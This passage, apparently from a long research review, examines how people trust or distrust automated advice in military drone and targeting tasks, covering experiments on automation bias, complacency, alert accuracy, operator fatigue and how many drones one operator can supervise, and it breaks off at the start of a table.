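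Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how reliance varies with knowledge of AI. They combined a short quiz, familiarity with the subject and experience of using or programming such systems into an index of AI background. After advice from an algorithm, people at the bottom of the index had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. That chance peaked at 25 per cent for people further up the index and fell to 16 per cent at the top. For familiarity alone, the rise was steeper, from 19 to 29 per cent, before falling to 22. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to use it.

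The curve is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. It measures every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so its peak is not necessarily where bias is greatest. The fall at high index scores also depends on few people. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The statistical model allowed for a curve with a single bend, and the many people with low and middling scores could largely determine its shape.

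A smaller result in the paper's appendix bears more directly on judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. The share that were corrections rose from around 50 per cent for people with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Calibrated trust should produce this pattern, but people with more AI background may also have differed in education or effort.

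Skill at the task also mattered. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Those who got none right changed their answers after AI advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. The perfect scorers were also more responsive to how well the algorithm had been tested, switching about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16 per cent for one still in testing.

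Participants changed their answers most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they changed them more often for an algorithm than for a human, perhaps because many thought a half-trained analyst was worse than half-trained software.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to their 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from the 2022 nine-country survey, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

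In the paper's main result, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. A statistical model in the paper gives 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Both pairs of figures cover largely the same errors but use different totals as the denominator.

The first pair, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, comes from 20 errors in 516 rounds for the cadets and 143 in 1,592 for the public. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but these totals seem too large for that. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, of which about 44 per cent came with AI advice and half were at the easier level. This gives about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the paper's 516, and the same calculation works for the public. Only about half of those rounds should have involved a disagreement, so the percentages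 are probably shares of all easier rounds with AI advice.

In about half of those rounds, the advice was right, so following it could not be a commission error. The statistical model left out the rounds with correct advice, which is why its percentages are roughly twice as high. It also adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and trust in AI.

Even the higher figures may understate how often people gave in to the AI, because some participants had already made the same mistake and so had no right answer to abandon. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If they were as accurate in the easier test rounds as in practice, cadets abandoned a right answer about one time in nine when the AI contradicted it, and the public about one time in three. The students in the drone task did so about half the time. Time pressure probably made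 cadets and the public less accurate than in practice, in which case their true rates were somewhat higher.

The results for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias. The cadets' figure equals 229 rejections in 516 rounds, but only about 258 of those rounds should have contained correct advice, so cadets would have rejected it almost nine times in ten.

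A simpler explanation is that the count includes cadets who rejected no advice, because they were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Cadets were right at first more often than the public, so counting these cases would have inflated their figure more than the public's. The near-identical percentages are therefore poor evidence that the two groups were equally averse to good advice, and the paper's comparison between aversion and bias is doubtful for the same reason.

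The paper also reports two sets of switching rates without explaining why they differ. In its summary tables, cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers after receiving advice and the public changed 23 per cent. In the text, the figures are 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets, so that finding is reasonably secure, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

In the second set of figures, cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public changed almost the same share in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Cadets switched 6.5 per cent of the time for AI and 6.1 per cent for humans, and the public 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. The apparent automation bias in this experiment may therefore be mostly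 a willingness to take advice, whether from a machine or a person.

Part of the cadets' advantage may come from being better at recognising aircraft. Suppose both groups believed the AI was right 70 per cent of the time. By the formula given earlier, a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time should expect the AI to be right in 41 per cent of disagreements, and so should usually keep their first answer. A member of the public who is right 52 per cent of the time should expect the AI to be right in 68 per cent of disagreements, and so should usually switch. Both would be acting sensibly, but the member of the public would make more commission errors when the AI was wrong.

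The cadets' advantage remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice accuracy, which is evidence that skill does not fully explain it. Practice accuracy on its own did not predict commission errors. But five practice rounds are a coarse measure of skill, so adjusting for them would remove only part of its effect. In the larger survey, higher practice accuracy did reduce switching.

The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were mostly American men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly female. Nearly three fifths of the cadets had a scientific or technical education, compared with just over a third of the public sample. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the public sample tended to agree. Without random assignment, the comparison cannot establish whether West Point's teaching caused any of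 the differences between the groups.

Chatbots also came into common use between the surveys of 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues consider the gap harmless because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason holds for recognising aircraft, but the experiment measured how people respond to an algorithm's advice, and three years of using chatbots could change that in either direction. The researchers concede that the cadets' greater exposure to AI is partly due to the later date. Repeating the public survey would be a fairly cheap way to find out how much this matters.

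### A replica of a targeting system

The largest military experiment suggests the opposite of what the drone task did. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, built a close replica of an AI decision-support system that armed forces use in targeting. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, set out two possibilities. Participants might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worried about AI's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

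Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from the system. The difference was largest when the expected collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, was high. He reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting and fairly criticizes legal scholars for assuming it without testing. He adds that one study with clear limitations cannot settle the matter.

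The study, however, mainly compares two sources of information. Commanders can approve fewer targets from software than from officers and still rely on the software too much. Suppose officers and software each propose 100 targets, of which 60 are sound. If commanders approve 90 of the officers' targets and 80 of the software's, they trust the software less, but they have still approved at least 20 unsound targets from the software and at least 30 from the officers.

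A lower approval rate also does not prove algorithm aversion. If participants had reason to think that human officers knew more about the target than a system did, their caution towards the system could be calibrated trust. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how accurate each source is, and in war commanders may not know that.

The researchers also tested explanations. According to the article's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adding "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between the groups, but the abstract's wording is safer to rely on. In both accounts, participants cared less about where the information came from when they had more of it to judge. This does not prove that they judged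 the targets better, because an explanation could also persuade them to approve a bad strike, and tests of explanations in other settings have had mixed results.

Research published by the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people may not always consider what an AI tool tells them, although the researchers write that most of their field assumes they will. They thought earlier studies had relied too heavily on surveys, so they put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded their choices. An operator who ignores the label on a truck and one who weighs it and rejects it can both end up with "civilian". If the label was right, an experiment that records only the final answer would count both as algorithm aversion, even though only the second operator considered the label.

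### Why the results differ

| | Simulated drone strikes | Aircraft recognition | Replica targeting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 US students; 423 US adults online | 9,000 adults in nine countries; 236 West Point cadets | 2,015 Israeli military personnel |
| **Decision** | Enemy or civilian, then whether to fire | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Whether to approve a strike |
| **Means of checking the advice** | Memory of a picture shown for 0.65 seconds | Visible features in easier rounds; one feature missing in harder rounds | More information in the version with explanations |
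| **Feedback on accuracy** | None | In practice rounds only | The abstract does not say |
| **Stakes in the scenario** | Civilian deaths from either kind of mistake | Confusing friend and enemy | Different levels of collateral damage |
| **Time limit** | None for the decision | 7 or 10 seconds | The abstract does not say |
| **Main measure** | Change from a recorded first judgement | Change from a recorded first judgement | Approval by source of information |

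The most convincing explanation for the differences is whether people could check the advice. In the drone task, the symbol had gone, so participants could only weigh an uncertain memory against the machine's confident advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide, and they seem to have abandoned fewer right answers. Among the Israeli personnel, who leaned towards algorithm aversion, more information narrowed the gap between how they responded to software and to human officers. If this explanation is right, better evidence weakens both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because people have less need to judge a recommendation by its source. A wrong label would then be more dangerous on a truck that appears for half a second between trees than on one standing in the open.

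Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It relies on comparisons between experiments that also differed in their participants and scenarios. A researcher could test it by running the drone task twice with the same participants and aid, leaving the symbol visible for a second look in only one version.

The stakes alone cannot explain why some people deferred and others resisted. Shereshevsky argues that people become reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. But Holbrook and colleagues showed participants images of innocent civilians and of the damage from a drone strike, and the participants still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. Which choice seemed cautious may matter more. In the drone task, failing to fire also killed civilians, whereas an officer who turns down a proposed strike avoids causing harm directly, though enemy fighters may survive to attack later.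 The greater caution at high levels of collateral damage could therefore be a reluctance to kill on a machine's recommendation. The American civilians' reluctance to change "ally" to "enemy" also fits this explanation.

An experiment could distinguish reluctance to kill from distrust of software by having the software sometimes advise against a strike that the participant wants to approve. People who distrust software in general would also reject this advice, whereas people who are reluctant to kill on the software's recommendation would accept the advice.

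Time limits do not explain the conflict, at least not in the obvious way. In the drone task, people with unlimited time to decide changed more answers than people who had 7 or 10 seconds. The extra time helped them little because they had nothing left to look at. In the aircraft survey, participants switched more in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of difficulty is hard to separate from that of time.

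Feedback from five practice rounds may have helped participants in the aircraft task. Someone with four right answers had some reason to resist a contradiction, and someone with one had some reason to accept it. Participants in the drone task had no such feedback and rated themselves below an aid that gave random answers. Neither group learned during the test rounds how accurate the adviser was. A drone operator may have months of experience with the same software, although in combat it can be hard to find out whether a label was right.

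Military experience is another possible explanation. The American civilians deferred most, the cadets less, and the Israeli personnel trusted software less than human officers. However, only the cadets and their comparison group did the same task, and none of the groups were working drone crews. Cadets have not yet commanded anyone in combat, and approving a strike using a replica of a targeting system is different from aiming a camera at a truck.

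In the drone and aircraft experiments, the aid was right about half the time, so anyone who could do better than chance would do best to ignore it. Armed forces are unlikely to keep software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Reliable software would be wrong less often, but its operators might be less likely to notice its errors. Because the experiments used such inaccurate aids, they cannot show which effect would be larger.

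Recording a first judgement probably also changes behaviour. Participants in the drone and aircraft tasks had to commit to an answer before they heard the advice, and the aircraft test reminded them of that answer when it let them change it. Many people would then feel some pressure to be consistent, or at least remember that they had seen something different. An analyst who receives video with boxes already drawn on it has no separate first judgement to defend, and might agree with a wrong label without ever having disagreed with it. The reversal rates in these experiments would not include that error.

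## What operators miss when the machine does the watching

The experiments on conflicting advice left out omission errors, in which people miss something because the aid did not flag it. Other researchers have counted what people miss while software does the monitoring, and have found that complacency can set in within half an hour.

### How a target goes unseen

Suppose software marks vehicles in a Reaper's video and is nearly always right. At first the sensor operator searches the whole picture, but finds that the software has already marked almost every vehicle in it. The operator also has a camera to steer and messages to read, so they start searching the unmarked parts less often. Then the software fails to mark a truck behind a wall. That part of the picture has no mark, just as it would if no truck were there, and the truck has gone by the time the operator next searches it.

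The operator may never discover the problem. In an invented example, each vehicle is in view for 10 seconds and the software marks 95 of every 100. An operator who searches the picture every 10 seconds and recognises every vehicle in it will find the other five, but one who searches every 30 seconds will find only one or two. Nothing on the screen shows that the remaining three or four were missed, so the operator's experience seems to confirm that searching less is safe.

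Skitka tested whether an aid makes people less watchful by giving one to half of a group of 80 students. They all used the simplified flight simulator from her study of pairs and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge going into the red. The aid failed to announce six of these. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Those with the aid estimated that it announced only 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still did not watch the gauges closely enough to catch all its failures.

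The aid nevertheless raised the overall score from 83.7 correct responses in 100 to 88.7. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly, but lost about two on the events it failed to announce and about four on those where it gave a wrong instruction. The aid is therefore a net benefit if all errors are equally harmful, but not if an error it introduces does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as one it prevents. An accuracy score counts all errors equally, but for a drone crew, overlooking a family beside a rocket launcher could easily be that much worse than overlooking an empty lorry.

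### Complacency in the laboratory

Researchers call it complacency when people watch an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they described as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had explained the method in an earlier report on the research, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults steered a symbol and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every 10 minutes, and the software corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

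Some participants used software that caught the same number of malfunctions in every 10-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, the software alternated between these two levels. After 40 minutes, people with the alternating software were catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions that it missed, while people with the constant software still caught far fewer. The 1993 article, which covers 40 participants in two experiments, reports a substantial gap between the two groups after about 20 minutes.

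Among people with constant software, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two of the 16 malfunctions or seven. This is odd, because frequent failures ought to keep people alert. The researchers' explanation is that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that consistent performance, good or mediocre, gives them no reason to revise it. However, with only 24 people divided among four versions of the software, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. For the final 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the software's monitoring. People who had used the constant software then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the others.

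Participants neglected the gauges partly because the researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, though also to catch whatever the software missed. Everyone received the same instructions, so they cannot explain why the groups differed, but they may have lowered detection in both. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because other work took their attention. A sensor operator who must also steer a camera is in a similar position.

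The result is a reason to look for ways of keeping people watchful with good software, for instance by planting test cases, rather than a reason for armed forces to buy erratic software. The constant and alternating versions had the same average reliability, so the comparison did not test an erratic aid against a better one. The alternating software caught 72 per cent of malfunctions on average, and a person who caught 80 per cent of the rest would bring the total to 94 per cent. With software that caught a constant 87.5 per cent, a person would need to catch only 55 per cent of the rest to reach the same total.

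The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also stated that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's result for omission errors but is too strong for commission errors, which she reduced by teaching students about them.

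Meeting more failures may help people recognise them. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (2025) cites a simulated lunar landing in which qualified pilots identified failures more accurately as failures became more frequent. In the paper's own experiment, 20 students at Beijing Jiaotong University steered by hand while software handled up to three other tasks. But when the software failed more often, or in more tasks at once, the students' workload rose, they steered worse and they trusted the software less. Some of these effects levelled off as failures increased. The paper also cites the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines flight. According to the paper, the pilots' high trust in automation kept them from noticing a faulty altimeter in time.

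### False alarms and misses have different effects

An operator can trust an aid's alerts but not its silence, or the reverse. Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance". They use "reliance" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean carrying on as normal when there is no alert. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People who leave the building when it sounds are complying, and people who stay at their desks when it is quiet are relying on it. For a drone operator, compliance might mean treating a marked truck as military, and reliance might mean assuming that an unmarked truck is harmless. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance to omission errors.

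False alarms mainly damage compliance, while misses mainly damage reliance. Someone who has checked ten alerts and found nothing will be slower to check the next, even if it is genuine. Someone who knows that the software overlooks vehicles will go back to searching the raw picture, which catches more of them but leaves less time for other work. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked during simulated drone missions. Participants had no aid, a perfect aid, or one that was right 60 per cent of the time and tended towards either false alerts or misses. The results were consistent with separate effects on compliance and reliance.

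*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation in which 68 people, not described as drone crew, monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Participants complied more with an aid that tended to miss conflicts and relied more on one that tended to give false alarms. Yamani, who worked on the experiment, says the imperfect aids were right 70 per cent of the time. He calls error rates of about 30 per cent unrealistically high, so the direction of these effects is more useful to drone units than their size.

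Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts. An earlier thesis, *Type of automation failure* (2004), had found that false alarms reduced trust significantly more than misses did. One likely reason the results differ is that Jackson and colleagues made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. On a real mission, misses are usually harder to notice. Everyone in the control station can see that the software has drawn a box around a cow, but nobody knows it has missed a truck unless someone happens to spot the truck. A crew may therefore complain about software that raises too many false alarms but be content with software that overlooks vehicles, even though the second kind needs closer watching.

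Errors in one device can also affect how people use another. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, asked participants to monitor two automated drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone made participants trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. If drone crews behave the same way, a poor vehicle detector could make them doubt a good route planner on the same screen.

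### Stated trust and actual use

How much operators say they trust the software may not predict how they behave, so asking them may not identify those who trust it too much. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study from the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested 17 active-duty Army aviators. They averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, but the study did not recruit them as drone operators. In each of four five-minute trials, they handled four tasks at once: monitoring a system, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any of the tasks, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

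The aviators answered a questionnaire about their general trust in automation before the trials and another about their trust in this system after each trial. Those with more general trust reported more trust in the system, but neither score predicted how long they used automation, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they accepted a prompt.

The task and the workload were better predictors. Aviators switched on automation unprompted for managing resources in 59 of the 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for radio calls in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high. This is a concern for drone crews, because an operator with too much to do may accept the software's help when there is least time to check its work.

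Automation improved the aviators' scores but did not reduce the workload they reported. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. The students in Skitka's study also found the task no easier with an aid, but they clearly monitored too little, so people's sense that they are working hard is poor evidence that they are checking.

The aviators used automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable. If their trust had matched its reliability, they should have used the more reliable version more. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough to people with four tasks to manage. Alternatively, five minutes may have been too short to tell the two apart, which would make the result less worrying for crews who use the same software for months.

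The study's failure to find a link between trust and behaviour should also be treated with caution. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak or moderate relationship. But a trust questionnaire would help to decide which operators need closer supervision only if the relationship were strong. Yamani reports a partial exception from the collision-avoidance experiment, where trust helped to explain how errors affected compliance but not how they affected reliance. A questionnaire may therefore be least informative about omission errors.

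### How often an alert is true

Operators need to know how often an alert is true, and the accuracy of the software does not settle this. The answer also depends on how common targets are. The share of alerts that are true is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *s* is the share of targets the software flags, and *f* is the share of other objects it flags by mistake.

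Suppose a drone watches a quiet valley where 10 of 1,000 objects are military targets. The software catches 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 targets and 49.5 of the 990 other objects. Only 9.5 of the 59 alerts, or 16 per cent, are true. Near a front line where 500 of 1,000 objects are targets, the same software with the same error rates produces 475 true alerts and 25 false ones.

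| | Quiet valley: 10 targets in 1,000 objects | Front line: 500 targets in 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| **True alerts** | 9.5 | 475 |
| **False alerts** | 49.5 | 25 |
| **Share of alerts that are true** | 16% | 95% |
| **Targets with no alert** | 0.5 | 25 |
| **Chance that an unmarked object is a target** | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 20 |

An operator in the valley soon learns, correctly, that about five alerts in six are false and that unmarked objects there are almost never targets. At the front, using the same software, that operator would make errors of both compliance and reliance by doubting alerts that are right 19 times in 20 and ignoring unmarked objects when one in 20 is a target.

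Moving from the front to the valley is more dangerous for civilians than moving the other way. An operator who learned at the front to accept every alert, because the software was nearly always right there, would accept about five false targets for every true one in the valley.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the software's threshold for flagging an object, but it will then miss more targets. Suppose it now catches 80 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. In the valley, 45 per cent of alerts will now be true, which should make operators take them more seriously. The software will miss two of the ten targets, but only about one unmarked object in 500 will be a target. At the front, the same setting will make nearly 99 per cent of alerts true, but one unmarked object in six will be a target. A setting that suits the valley would therefore require front-line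 operators to search the raw picture much more thoroughly.

In practice, the software's error rates would also change with the terrain, and nobody would know the true number of targets. A unit can still estimate how often alerts are correct by recording what happened after each one. Estimating how often video without an alert contains a target is harder, because someone has to search that video.

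### Long missions and changing theatres

Reaper pilots and sensor operators had to qualify in at least two theatres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* (2019). They typically flew in only one theatre on a given day but might fly in another the next. Colonel Julian Cheater, who commanded a Reaper wing, wanted crews to specialise and limited squadrons to two theatres because each had its own rules of engagement and operating instructions. If crews use detection software, the share of alerts that are true is also likely to differ between theatres, which is another argument for his limit.

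Missions could last more than 20 hours, and crews worked in three shifts, with each person flying for at most eight hours. A new shift can look at the scene anew, but it may not correct an omission error, because the handover can't include a truck that neither the outgoing crew nor the software noticed.

Long shifts can be tiring even when little happens. Between 2009 and 2011, Air Force researchers surveyed more than 800 people who crewed Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks, all large surveillance drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots had high operational stress, as did 41 per cent of sensor operators and 39 per cent of intelligence coordinators. The researchers linked stress and exhaustion more often to long, erratic schedules than to exposure to combat. The main causes were long hours, frequent shift changes, too few staff and the "mind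 numbing" work of watching sensor feeds.

The Global Hawk figures support this explanation. The aircraft carries no weapons, yet 44 per cent of its pilots and 48 per cent of its sensor operators reported high stress, about the same as in the armed units. However, the survey did not measure how many targets operators missed.

Staffing improved after the survey, and by February 2019 Air Force drone crews were close to full strength for the first time, although the pace of operations remained intense. If a pilot became too tired, the squadron and the command it was supporting could decide to stop the crew flying. That safeguard depends on someone noticing the tiredness and being willing to interrupt the mission, even though soldiers on the ground may be relying on the video.

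Experiments on drone supervision show that performance can fall even without combat stress. In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, 131 participants supervised several drones in a two-hour simulated mission, with an automated aid of high or low reliability. They performed worse over time and reported feeling less engaged. The researchers took this as a sign of passive fatigue, which monotonous work can cause. The mission was much shorter than a Reaper crew's eight hours, but it also lacked the real consequences that might keep a crew alert.

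Findings from older vigilance tests, in which people watch a single display for rare signals, may not apply directly to drone supervision. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, notes that people supervising several drones must switch attention between tasks, with support from automation. Switching may relieve the monotony, but it also takes attention away from the raw picture, as it did in the complacency experiments.

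The Air Force researchers recommended better work-rest cycles and shift rotations, which should help with exhaustion. These changes are less likely to prevent complacency, which Parasuraman and colleagues observed in people who had been working for only about 20 minutes. Even if a shift were cut from eight hours to four, an operator could still stop checking what the software had not marked long before the shift ended.

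## How many drones one operator can judge for

Giving one operator several drones makes omission errors more likely. Armed forces accept this risk because they are short of operators and because operators spend much of their time on flying that requires no judgement about targets.

### Why forces raise the span of control

Lasar's Group, the Ukrainian unit that sends out up to five bombers under one pilot, attacks targets 35 to 60 kilometres from its launch sites. The flight takes more than 25 minutes each way, according to Mukhina, so a pilot flying a single bomber spends most of an hour in transit for a few minutes over the target. Route-planning software now handles the transit, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up the strike.

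According to Censor.NET's article *Lasar's Group*, the unit had 1,300 people in 2025, with 90 to 100 crews preparing drones each night. Its members told LB.ua (2026) that they had gone public because they needed recruits and money to expand, which gives them a reason to advertise the system. Mukhina's account has no figures on how often pilots chose the wrong target with one bomber or with five.

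Reconnaissance is a harder case. Andrii Chulyk, who runs a company that sells autonomy modules for drones, estimates that it accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy. With his company's module, a small drone flies to an observation point, works for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the operator only has to turn the camera and watch the video. A bomber pilot has to judge a target for a few minutes per flight, but someone with three reconnaissance drones on station must interpret three live video feeds for half an hour or more.

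The US Air Force has tried a smaller increase. In December 2023, a pilot and a sensor operator at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico flew three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, crews at other control stations handled take-off and landing, while the pair moved the aircraft's holding patterns, flew a climb and a descent, and operated the cameras as if on a surveillance mission. The test showed that two people could control three aircraft through one interface. It did not involve a strike, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the crew had to identify anything.

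*Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, presents the flight as a step towards one crew, or even one operator, controlling several types of drone. Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, who led Air Force Special Operations Command at the time, complained that keeping a single Reaper patrol going took more than 150 people. Three shifts of a pilot and a sensor operator fill only six seats a day. Even allowing for leave and training, sharing crews between aircraft would save only part of that manpower, and the reduction would be among the people who look at the target.

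### How to calculate fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of the largest number of robots one operator can manage effectively. Robotics researchers first proposed the calculation for ground robots, and *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) extended it to drones. The calculation starts from neglect time (*NT*), which is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (*IT*), which is how long the operator needs to restore that performance.

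Each drone goes through a cycle of length *NT* + *IT*, and occupies the operator for *IT* of it. If the drones take turns perfectly, the number that fit into one cycle is

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

The extra one is the drone that the operator is attending to while the others fly alone.

If each Ukrainian bomber flies alone for 50 minutes, out and back, and needs 5 minutes of the pilot's attention at the target, fan-out is 50/5 + 1, or 11 drones. A pilot with 11 bombers would be busy for all 55 minutes of the cycle, which nobody could keep up for long. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That limit would allow seven bombers. Five, the Ukrainian unit's maximum, would keep the pilot busy for 25 minutes in 55, or 45 per cent of the time, so on these assumptions the unit's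 maximum looks cautious.

But this holds only if the bombers arrive at different times. If five arrive together and each needs five minutes, the last one waits 20 minutes. The pilot could instead spend one minute on each target, which would cut the longest wait to four minutes but also remove most of the time for checking.

Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula by adding waiting time (*WT*) to the time that each drone needs:

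fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. The table includes only time spent in the queue, and assumes that the bombers arrive together on every raid.

| Bombers arriving together | Wait for the last one | Average wait | Corrected fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 11 |
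| 3 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 5 |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 4.3 |

The corrected estimate is still above the number of bombers in the air when there are four, but falls below it when there are five. A pilot could still attack with all five, but only with long waits, during which a bomber uses power and its target may move.

Launching the bombers five minutes apart would remove the queue. Mukhina describes bombing runs "one after another", so Lasar's Group may already do something like this. But a detour or a headwind could bring the drones together again, and a commander may want them to arrive at the same time to give the defenders less warning.

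### When nobody notices that a drone needs help

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times and found that queues were the smaller problem. Their 12 participants were students, officer trainees and serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operational experience with drones. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They had to change the plan in response to unexpected events 7 times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one.

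When participants failed to notice that a drone needed help, the lapse lasted 264 seconds on average. Dealing with a problem took an average of 82 seconds, and waiting in a queue took 35. Typical lapses included forgetting to fire at a target, which left a drone circling needlessly, and letting a drone fly into a threat area. Lapses made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easy sessions and 72 per cent in the hard ones.

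Including the waits lowered the estimated span by 36 to 67 per cent in the hard sessions, depending on how much the software did. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The more useful finding is that people overlooked drones that needed attention even with that much automation, because a formula based only on neglect and interaction times leaves this out.

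### A span for flying and a span for judging

Cummings and Mitchell timed how quickly people attended to their drones, but did not measure whether they judged targets correctly. An operator may be able to fly more drones than they can judge for, because a drone that needs no steering for 50 minutes may be watching a scene that changes in seconds.

Suppose an operator is watching several possible targets before a strike and needs a 20-second look at each one every minute to be reasonably sure that no civilian has walked into view. Interaction time is then 20 seconds, neglect time is 40 seconds, and fan-out, the number of drones the operator can handle, is three. If the picture is poor and each look takes 30 seconds, fan-out falls to two. Fan-out stays this low even if the drones can fly themselves for an hour, because the operator still has to check each target every minute.

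Interaction time also depends on how carefully the operator works. A bomber pilot who spends five minutes on each target has a fan-out of 11. If the pilot starts accepting the software's label after one minute, the same formula gives 51. A unit that calculates the span from its operators' current times would therefore mistake automation bias for spare capacity and give more drones to operators who have stopped checking. The unit should use the time a proper check takes, which it can find by testing operators on targets whose identity the testers know.

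### What happens to accuracy with more drones

In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) measured target identification by 24 US Air Force Academy cadets, who supervised three simulated drones for eight minutes and five for another eight. The cadets marked enemy tanks in images from the drones, identified unknown aircraft, accepted or rejected new routes that the software proposed, responded to a warning light, and counted symbols on a map.

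| | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|
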